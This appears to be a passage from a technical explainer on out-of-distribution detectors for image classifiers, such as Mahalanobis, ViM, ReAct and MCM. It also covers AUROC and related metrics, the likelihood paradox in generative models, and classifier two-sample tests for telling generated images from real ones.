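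ATLI, the detector of Shijo and colleagues, uses artificial OOD examples to decide which of the lower logits should count for an input and which against it. Half of these examples are blends of two training images from different classes, and half are feature vectors from unlikely regions around the training features. ATLI sorts each input's logits and rescales each position in the ranking by its mean and spread on training images. It keeps the 10% of positions that best separate the artificial examples from training images. A position gets a plus sign if training images have the higher logits there and a minus sign if the artificial examples do. ATLI's score is the rescaled maximum plus the signed average of the other positions it kept.

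Averaged over six networks, ATLI lowered FPR95 from 54.51% for MLS to 47.78% and raised AUROC from 81.89% to 86.86%. On MobileNetV3, however, the plain energy score had a lower FPR95 than ATLI. ATLI's results also depend on which fakes it uses. With only the artificial feature vectors, its AUROC fell to 77.18%, well below that of MLS.

None of the detectors in this group respond to features that no class weight uses, so the generated dog and the real one get the same score in every column of the table. ODIN goes back to the image, but only to find changes that affect the logits. MSP, GEN and LogitGap also discard the overall level of the logits, and MLS discards every logit below the maximum.

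### Distances between features

A detector can avoid that loss by comparing the feature vector with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector stores the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. Its score is

s(x) = max_c −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation. A deviation along a direction where training images hardly vary counts for much more than the same deviation elsewhere.

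Suppose the training dogs average (3, 7, 0), the second feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the third has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the features are uncorrelated. The cactus differs from the average dog by 6 in the second feature, which is three standard deviations, so its score is −9. The generated dog differs by 4 in the third feature, which is eight standard deviations, so its score is −64. The generated dog now has the lowest score of the three pictures, although no logit score could separate it from a real dog.

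The Mahalanobis detector has nothing to tune in its basic form, but it needs labelled training images and assumes that every class forms a cluster of the same shape. Its results vary widely. For near-OOD images on an ImageNet ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 55.44%, barely above chance, compared with 76.46% for MLS. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on ResNet-50-D, a refined version of the same design, with 88.11% for Mahalanobis and 75.47% for MLS. The two teams used partly different test sets, but the networks probably matter too. ResNet-50-D is about four points more accurate on ImageNet, and modern training recipes tend to hurt logit scores more than distance-based scores.

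The nearest-neighbour detector drops the assumption about clusters. It stores the feature vectors of many training images, finds the k-th closest to the new input's vector, and uses minus that distance:

s(x) = −‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖.

The k-nearest-neighbor detector usually scales all vectors to length 1, so it uses their direction and discards their length. Its main setting is k. It needs a lot of memory and must search the stored features for every input, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these features could leak information about the training images. It had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, 90.64%, but fell to 71.10% on ImageNet, below even MSP.

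The performance of distance-based detectors also depends less on whether the classifier is right. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) computed AUROC separately for ImageNet test images that a network had classified correctly and incorrectly. MSP separated the correctly classified images from OOD ones with an AUROC of 90.72%, but the misclassified ones with only 67.70%. The nearest-neighbour AUROCs were 89.13% and 83.96%. Much of what MSP detects is therefore the network's difficulty in classifying an image, and many in-distribution images are also difficult to classify.

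The features can come from a network other than the classifier. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels. With ImageNet as the reference data and no further training, DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.27% on four common OOD sets. The best result from SigCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, was 54.23%. Fine-tuning DINOv2 to classify ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sets, as one would expect if classification training discards features that don't help tell the classes apart.

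A very large image collection used to pretrain a network may already include the "unknown" objects. A good score with such a network shows that the objects are far from the reference images, not that they are new to the network. Krumpl and colleagues used only ImageNet-trained networks for this reason.

Liu and colleagues suggest that features may add little to logits, citing the neural collapse hypothesis that the last layer's features end up containing hardly any information beyond the logits. Their own results count against this suggestion, since adding a feature-based term to GEN raised its average AUROC from 80.00% to 91.61% on one network.

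Still, features are a heavily reduced version of the image. A ResNet-50 usually turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, and a detector that uses only those features can't detect any trace of a generator that earlier layers removed. A distance-based detector then reduces the features to one number, so two inputs that differ from the training data in different ways can get the same score.

### Combining features and logits

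ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds such a term to the energy score. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and treats the space they span as normal. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this space is the residual, and ViM subtracts its length from the energy score:

ViM(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − α ‖residual‖.

The factor α scales the residual length so that its average over the training images equals the average largest logit. The scaled length can be thought of as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The main setting is the number of directions that count as normal.

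Suppose the first two features of the invented classifier span the normal space. If training images have an average residual of 0.5 and an average largest logit of 8, α is 8 / 0.5 = 16. The generated dog has a residual of 4, which lowers its score by 16 × 4 = 64. The real dog and the cactus have no residual, so their energy scores don't change.

| Input | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Energy after logit scaling |
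|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 8.05 | 0 | 8.05 | 16.33 |
| Photograph of a cactus | 5.05 | −9 | 5.05 | 8.89 |
| Generated picture of a dog | 8.05 | −64 | −55.95 | 32.00 |

ViM does best on images that look very different from the training data. With the network BiT, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 98.92% on photographs of textures, where MLS had 81.65%. ViM can do worse than the logits alone on new objects that resemble the known classes. Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 72.08% for near-OOD images on ImageNet, about four points below MLS. An unknown animal probably activates much the same features as known animals, which leaves little residual to measure. ViM keeps information that the logits lose, but it uses only the length of the residual and discards its direction.

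### Altered activations

Several detectors alter the features, also called activations, before computing the energy score. They build on the finding behind ReAct that OOD images often produce a few abnormally large activations. ReAct replaces each feature fᵢ with min(fᵢ, b), where the limit b is a high percentile of the activations on training images, and then computes the logits and the energy as usual.

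With b = 7, clipping does not change the dog photograph's features (3, 7, 0) or its energy score of 8.05. It changes the input (0, 16, 0) to (0, 7, 0) and lowers its energy score from 9.10 to 4.60, so the photograph now scores higher, as it should.

ASH and SCALE need no training data. For each input, ASH sets the smallest activations to zero. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by exp(S₁/S₂), where S₁ is the sum of all the activations and S₂ is the sum of those that remain. SCALE multiplies all the activations by the same kind of factor, without removing any. The main setting for both is the share of activations that count as large.

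LTS, a closely related method, leaves the features unchanged. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the logits by (S₁/S₂)² and then compute the energy. S₁ is the sum of all the activations, and S₂ is the sum of the largest ones. The factor is close to 1 when a few very large features account for most of the total activation, and larger when the activation is spread more widely, as it tends to be for familiar images.

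The last column of the table applies LTS with one large activation out of three. The dog's factor is (10/7)², or about 2.04, and the cactus's is (4/3)², or about 1.78, so the gap between their scores grows from 3 to about 7.4. The generated dog also activates the third feature, which raises its factor to (14/7)² = 4 and its score to 32, the highest of all. This moves the score in the wrong direction, so a detector of this kind could rank generated images as more familiar than real ones, and someone who looked only for lower scores would miss them.

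These methods depend on how activations usually behave in one kind of network. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 that researchers commonly use to develop them, Zhang and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 95.74% for ASH, 93.67% for ReAct and 89.57% for MLS. ASH and ReAct got much worse on transformers. In the comparison by Shijo and colleagues, SCALE averaged 75.69% over six networks, about six points below MLS, and scored 58.33% on EfficientNetV2. LTS, which its designers present as working well across architectures, averaged 80.18%, also below MLS.

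ReAct discards the size of any activation above its limit, and ASH removes small activations. Both then compute a score from the logits, so they miss feature differences that don't change the logits, as any logit score does. The scaling factors recover a little of this lost information because they depend on every feature, but they use only a ratio of sums, which doesn't show which features were active.

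### Image-text models

CLIP and similar models learned from pictures with captions. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify a picture of a dog, the user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's. Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns these cosines s₁, …, s_K into a score by softmax:

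MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

This is the MSP formula with a temperature τ and cosines as logits, but it needs only the class names and no training on those classes. The temperature has a large effect on the score. If the cosines are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the score is 0.36 for τ = 1 and above 0.999 for τ = 0.01.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results for several detectors on the same CLIP model, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data and three sets of closely related objects as OOD. The average AUROC was 79.23% for LogitGap, 77.15% for MCM, 76.96% for MLS and 74.80% for energy. The choice of formula thus matters little here, and CLIP still has trouble with objects close to the known classes, even though it was trained on a huge range of images.

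Later methods add texts for unfamiliar things, such as "an unrelated object", so that an OOD image has something else to match. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that this improved separation, and that detection was robust to noise in the images but changed considerably with the wording of the texts. So the wording is a setting to tune, which is awkward because there is no natural list of alternatives to try.

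Lee and colleagues conclude that image-text detectors are better than image-only ones, but they formalise a much weaker claim, that an image-text detector does at least as well as the worse of an image-only and a text-only one. A text-only detector has no information about the image, so almost any detector would satisfy this. The DINOv2 results also count against their conclusion. Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its training captions, which describe an image as a whole and so do little to make the model keep fine detail. That detail is mostly gone before MCM is applied, and the cosine then discards the length of the image vector. Tolerance of noise is useful for recognising a dog in a poor photograph, but it also means that small differences in pixels hardly affect the score.

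### Choosing settings with OOD examples

Most of these detectors have at least one setting, such as ODIN's temperature or ReAct's limit on activations. The easiest way to choose it is to try several values and keep the one that best separates familiar images from OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for doing this with the test images, which makes the results too optimistic.

Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose an engineer tries 20 useless settings, each with a true AUROC of 0.50, and the measured AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best measured value will be about 0.54 on average. Settings tested on the same images have related errors, so the gain would usually be smaller, but the bias is always upward.

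The rest of the advantage is real but narrow, because a temperature that suits photographs of textures may not suit unknown animals, and whoever deploys a detector doesn't know which it will receive. Tuning on examples of what the method is meant to detect also makes it more like an ordinary classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, though the paper's readers may assume it wasn't tuned this way.

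Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual protocol, which evaluates detectors directly on the test sets, is unsuitable for real applications. GEN led the other post-hoc detectors by an average of at least 3.5 AUROC points on their main benchmark, which they also used to compare values of γ and M. Its lead was 1 point on two further sets of scene photographs, which they describe as completely unseen. The scene sets may favour GEN less, but tuning γ and M on the main benchmark would also produce a smaller lead on new data.

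*OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside OOD images for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test. This is a clear improvement, but the separation is incomplete. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O and the rest of that collection is one of the test sets, so both share the same source and style. LogitGap and ATLI tune on artificial OOD images instead of real ones, but the tuning then depends on which artificial images are chosen.

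### Where the methods stand

The table gives AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5*, which Zhang and colleagues published in a journal in October 2024. The CIFAR-10 figures average three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet figures come from one standard ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
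| MLS | 87.52% | 91.10% | 76.46% | 89.57% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

No detector is best in every column. ASH is the best on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. For near-OOD images on ImageNet, the best detector beat MLS by only 1.7 points. Changing the network helped more. Using a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly distorted versions of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD result from 78.17% to 82.16%.

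Papers that propose detectors often report much higher figures. Djurisic and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.61% for ASH-S on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.57% for the energy score. They used a different network, DenseNet-101, and six OOD sets that include resized scene photographs from LSUN. Zhang and colleagues leave those photographs out of their benchmark because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Such artefacts make it hard to tell whether a detector responds to an image's content or to how the file was processed.

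In the largest recent comparison, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight OOD sets. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but both SCALE and ReAct did nearly their best on the network trained with the original recipe and often much worse on the others. Both rely on activation patterns that newer recipes change.

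The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either one alone. Accuracy was little help in choosing a network. The rank correlation between accuracy and OOD detection performance was 0.38 among networks up to the accuracy of the original recipe, and −0.08 among more accurate ones. This limits the earlier finding that better classifiers are better at recognising new classes.

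The same detector on the same architecture can rank near the top in one study and near the bottom in another. GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers with those on training images, was among the strongest and most consistent detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' study. In *OpenOOD v1.5* it was among the weakest on ImageNet, with 61.70% for near-OOD and 79.71% for far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues also tested on handwritten digits, clothing images and synthetic patterns, which may suit GRAM, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the implementations or settings differed too.

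All these rankings measure how well a detector finds new classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that counts corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images of the known classes as in-distribution. On ImageNet, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points, and MSP's fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, because the scores dropped for many images of known classes whose appearance had changed. The changes often made the classifier fail too, and its accuracy on the mixed set of original and changed images was only 54.35%. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the scores behave when an image looks different but the classifier still recognises it easily.

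## Measuring a detector with AUROC

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which summarise how a detector performs across all thresholds. You can compute one by hand from eight scores.

### Building the curve

Suppose MLS gives four real photographs the scores 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four OOD images the scores 7, 5, 3 and 2. The threshold starts above 9, where the detector accepts nothing, and is lowered past one score at a time. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real photographs accepted, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD images accepted.

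| Threshold | Newly accepted image | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Real | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | Real | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | OOD | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Real | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | OOD | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Real | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | OOD | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | OOD | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. Each real image moves the curve up by a quarter, and each OOD image moves it right by a quarter. AUROC is the area under this curve. Each of the four steps to the right has a column under it 0.25 wide, and the columns are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 high, so the area is 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

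Counting pairs gives the same number. The four real and four OOD images form 4 × 4 = 16 real-OOD pairs. The real images with scores of 9 and 8 are each above all four OOD images, the 6 is above three, and the 4 is above two. The real image therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.8125. The methods agree because the height of each column is the share of real images that score above that column's OOD image.

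A tie counts as half a win, as in the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025). If the OOD image with a score of 7 had scored 8, the total would be 12.5 wins and the AUROC about 0.78. Ties can matter for MSP, because a very confident network's top probability often rounds to exactly 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm does not change it, so MSP and log MSP have the same AUROC, and one can compare detectors whose scores have different scales.

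AUROC is the Mann-Whitney statistic U divided by the number of pairs. The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, pools two groups of numbers and ranks them to test whether one group tends to rank higher. In the example, the real images have ranks 3, 5, 7 and 8 counting from the lowest score, which add up to 23. The lowest possible sum for four images is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The difference, 13, is U, and it equals the number of pairs in which the real image scores higher. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with this link. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the rank-sum test to check that their detectors did better than chance.

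### How far chance can move it

An AUROC of 0.81 from eight images is weak evidence that the detector works. If real and OOD scores came from the same distribution, all 70 arrangements of four real and four OOD images in the ranking would be equally likely. Seven of them have 13 or more wins, so a useless detector would score at least this high one time in ten.

With more images, the AUROC of a useless detector follows a bell curve around 0.5. For n real and m OOD images with equal score distributions and no ties, its standard deviation is

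√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)),

as *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) derives from the distribution of U. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5.

| Real images | OOD images | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.443 to 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.492 to 0.508 |
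| 50,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.460 to 0.540 |

With equal groups, the standard deviation is close to 1/√(6n), so halving it takes four times as many images. The smaller group limits the precision, as the last row shows, so someone with 200 generated images gains little by collecting more than a few thousand real ones. The formula also assumes independent samples, so 10,000 generated images made up of 100 variations on each of 100 prompts may give a much less precise result than the table suggests.

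The formula is only right when the two score distributions are equal, but unequal distributions can also have an AUROC of 0.5. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, drawing 1,000 samples from each. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUROC averaged 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.0155, while the formula gives 0.0129. About 10% of results would fall outside the formula's 95% range.

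When the AUROC is not at chance, DeLong's method is the usual way to estimate its variance, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. For every real image, it computes the share of OOD images that score lower, and for every OOD image, the share of real images that score higher. It then divides the variance of each list by the number of images in it and adds the two results. In the eight-score example, this gives a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.14. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so such intervals are unreliable for tiny samples. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) shows that DeLong's estimate can also be biased in small samples, and derives an unbiased one.

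*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) describes Hanley and McNeil's older formula, which assumes that the scores are exponentially distributed. For an AUROC of 0.80 with 200 images in each group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.022 and an interval from about 0.76 to 0.84. This interval is narrower than the range around 0.5 because chance has less effect on how the images are ranked when the detector is good.

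The bootstrap uses repeated resampling instead of the formula. To compare two AUROCs, the software package *pROC* draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the original measurements, keeping the number from each group fixed. It recomputes both AUROCs on each sample and uses the spread of their differences. When two detectors score the same images, an unusual batch of photographs tends to affect both, so comparing their separate confidence intervals can hide a real difference. DeLong's test also accounts for this because, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, it estimates how the two AUROCs vary together.

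### FPR95 and the shape of the curve

A deployed detector uses one threshold, so its users care about one point on the curve. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, defines FPR95 as the FPR at the point where TPR is 95%. In the eight-score example, accepting at least 95% of the four real images means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 4 and FPR95 is 0.5.

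Two detectors can have the same AUROC and differ greatly at a given threshold. Suppose detector A ranks half of the real images above every generated one and mixes the other half evenly with the generated images. Detector B ranks half of the generated images below every real one and mixes the other half evenly with the real images. A's ROC curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.5, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. B's rises in a straight line to a TPR of 1 at an FPR of 0.5 and stays there. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75.

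| Detector | AUROC | Real images accepted at 1% FPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 50.5% | 90% |
| B | 0.75 | 2% | 47.5% |

Detector A is better for certifying photographs as authentic, because it can accept half of the real ones while accepting almost no fakes, whereas detector B is better for catching fakes without flagging any real photographs. B has a much better FPR95, which doesn't reflect A's strength at all. A partial AUROC, which *pROC* can also compute, measures the area under only the part of the curve that matters for the application.

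Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors in three groups, with almost identical AUROCs within each group. One detector had an AUROC above 95%, but its scores for the two kinds of image were so close together that a slightly wrong threshold would reject many familiar images or accept many OOD ones. They proposed a new measure that rewards wide gaps between the scores of familiar and OOD images. The measure assumes scores between 0 and 1, and rescaling the scores changes its value, so it is awkward to use with MLS.

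Papers disagree about which group counts as positive. If OOD images are positive, "FPR95" can mean the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD ones. The false-alarm rates for MSP and MLS on BDD-Anomaly are measured this way, so they aren't comparable with the ImageNet FPR95 figures. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats OOD images as positive but still sets the threshold by accepting 95% of familiar ones, so knowing which group is positive isn't enough to tell which quantity a paper reports.

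### AUPR and the mix of images

Precision is the share of accepted images that are real, and recall is another name for TPR. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point where the detector accepts another real image. In the eight-score example, the precision at those four points is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so AUPR is 0.85.

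If there are ten copies of every OOD image, the share of OOD images accepted at each threshold stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.8125. But the real image with a score of 6 now comes after ten OOD images with a score of 7, so precision falls to 3/13 at that image and to 4/24 at the last real image. AUPR drops to 0.60.

AUPR therefore depends on how common each kind of image is, and a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positive images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 89% with the CIFAR-10 images as positives and 97% with the scenes as positives. A random detector would have scored about 33% in the first case and 67% in the second. The AUROC was 95% in both cases.

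AUPR's sensitivity to the mix of real and synthetic images is useful when the test set has the same mix as the application. If one upload in a thousand is synthetic, even a detector with a high AUROC may raise mostly false alarms, and its AUPR with synthetic images as positives would then be low. In a benchmark, though, the mix usually depends on how many images of each kind were collected, which is why *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports AUPR separately for each proportion of OOD samples.

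### When AUROC falls below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.1 means that a random OOD image outscores a random real one 90% of the time. The score separates the two sources as well as one with an AUROC of 0.9, but in the unexpected direction. When the question is whether two sources differ, what matters is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction. With 200 images from each source, chance could explain an AUROC of 0.47 but not one of 0.1.

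The best-known example comes from generative models that can compute how probable an image is. A normalizing flow, for example, learns a reversible transformation between images and a simple bell-curve distribution, which lets it assign each image a likelihood (strictly, a probability density). This likelihood can be used as a familiarity score. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for both Glow, which is a flow, and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel.

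Serrà and colleagues traced the effect to how simple the images are. They took images of random noise, averaged them over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and found that the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across their data sets, the correlation between likelihood and the size of a losslessly compressed image file was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Correcting the score for compressed size raised the AUROC for SVHN to 0.950 with Glow and 0.929 with PixelCNN++. For CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, the AUROC with PixelCNN++ rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

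A model can give high likelihood to images it would almost never generate. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. A typical sample has a squared distance from the centre of about 3,072, so its log density is about 1,536 lower. Yet samples almost never land near the centre, because that region has so little volume. Images clustered there would score above nearly every genuine sample. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that something similar happens when simple images lie on low-dimensional surfaces, where a model can have a very high density but little total probability.

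Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an equation that shows why better training need not help. Let P be the training source, Q the OOD source and M the model. Then

average log-likelihood of P − average log-likelihood of Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, which is larger for more varied sources, and KL measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. A perfect model has KL(P‖M) = 0, but the difference can still be negative if Q is much less varied than P. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and the AUROC rose towards 1.

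The practical method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, as judged by a separate pretrained network. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. This suggests that most of the detection comes from the pretrained network, and that the likelihood mainly reflects how much noise was added.

The problem persists in newer models. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. Likelihood became useful when they trained the diffusion model on a classifier's features instead. There is no agreed explanation for all the failures. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental cause as unresolved and notes that complexity cannot be the reason when both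 data sets are equally complex.

Reversing the sign of the likelihood doesn't work in general. Glow had an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN but 1.000 for random noise, so reversing the score would raise the first to 0.917 and lower the second to 0. A detector could instead reject likelihoods that are either too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed such a test, but Serrà and colleagues point out that it needs batches of inputs of the same type.

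In the Glow experiments, Serrà and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10's training images, as the in-distribution set, with its test images and got an AUROC of 0.564. The model tended to give higher likelihoods to images it was trained on. If they used all 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation under chance would be about 0.003, so sampling error can't explain the gap from 0.5.

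### One AUROC for each pair of data sets

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular sets of images, so changing the OOD set changes the AUROC, sometimes completely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN and SNGP, which trains a modified network, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| OOD set | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, FPR95 | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
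| TinyImageNet (objects) | 99.11% | 4.30% | 97.38% | 14.11% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11.40% | 99.09% | 5.02% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90% | 50.92% | 99.06% | 4.95% |

ODIN is the better detector on TinyImageNet but much worse on SVHN. At the usual threshold, it would accept half of the house numbers, even though its AUROC there is nearly 90%.

The spread can be even wider. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, with ImageNet as the reference data, the same detector had an AUROC of 89% for textures and 41% for iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. Its average over four OOD sets was 64%, far from both results. Averaging can also make near-perfect separation look like chance. Glow's AUROC was 0.024 for images of a single flat colour and 1.000 for noise, which gives a mean of 0.512, although the score separates each set from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, in opposite directions.

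Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that OOD benchmarks mostly test new classes and ignore milder changes in appearance. They also argue that the "outlier" label is the wrong target, since the stated purpose of most detectors is to catch a classifier's mistakes, and an image from another source may be classified correctly. The second objection matters little when the goal is to identify generated images, because the goal is then to determine the source. The first matters more, because a detector's AUROC on textures or house numbers is a poor guide to its AUROC on synthetic dogs. A figure for one generator's dogs may also not hold for another's, or for the same pictures after resizing or compression.

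## Using a classifier to test whether two sources differ

One can test whether two sets of images come from the same source by training a new classifier to tell them apart and checking whether it succeeds, instead of relying on an existing score.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 images from a camera (source P) and 1,000 from an image generator (source Q). Her null hypothesis is that P = Q. She reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and computes its p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if P = Q. If the p-value is below a significance level she chose in advance, often 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, she will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability of detecting one.

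### The classifier two-sample test

In the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), the statistic is a classifier's accuracy. The idea is older, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out its properties for modern networks. The test has five steps:

1. Label every real image 0 and every generated image 1.
2. Shuffle the 2,000 images and split them, for example into 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.
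3. Train a two-class classifier on the training images.
4. Classify the test images and count the share of correct answers.
5. Compare that share with what chance would produce if P = Q.

If P = Q, an image contains no information about its label, so any classifier has a probability of 1/2 of being right on each test image. The number of correct answers is then distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

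With 1,000 test images, the standard deviation of the accuracy when P = Q is √(1/4,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 5% threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, or 52.6%. An accuracy of 54% would be 2.5 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.006. The test images must be new to the classifier, because a large network can memorise its training images and label all of them correctly even if P = Q.

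A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. In the first, the researcher keeps the trained classifier, shuffles the labels of the test images many times, and recomputes the accuracy each time. In the second, she shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier for each shuffle. In both, she rejects the null hypothesis if the original accuracy is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for any sample size. Retraining may have more power, but it takes far more computation.

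### How many samples the test needs

Let the classifier's true accuracy be 1/2 + ε, and let n be the number of test samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is approximately

power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level.

If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, ε is 0.02. With 1,000 test samples, the numerator ε√n − z/2 is 0.632 − 0.822 = −0.190, and the denominator is 0.4996. The power is Φ(−0.38) = 0.35, so the test misses the difference about two times in three. With 10,000 test samples, ε√n is 2, the ratio is 2.36, and the power is 99%.

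| True accuracy | Power, 100 test samples | Power, 1,000 | Power, 10,000 | Test samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7% | 16% | 64% | about 15,500 |
| 52% | 11% | 35% | 99% | about 3,900 |
| 55% | 26% | 94% | over 99.9% | about 620 |
| 60% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 150 |

When the classifier's accuracy is half as far above chance, the test needs four times as many samples. The table counts only test samples, but the classifier also needs training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer samples for the test.

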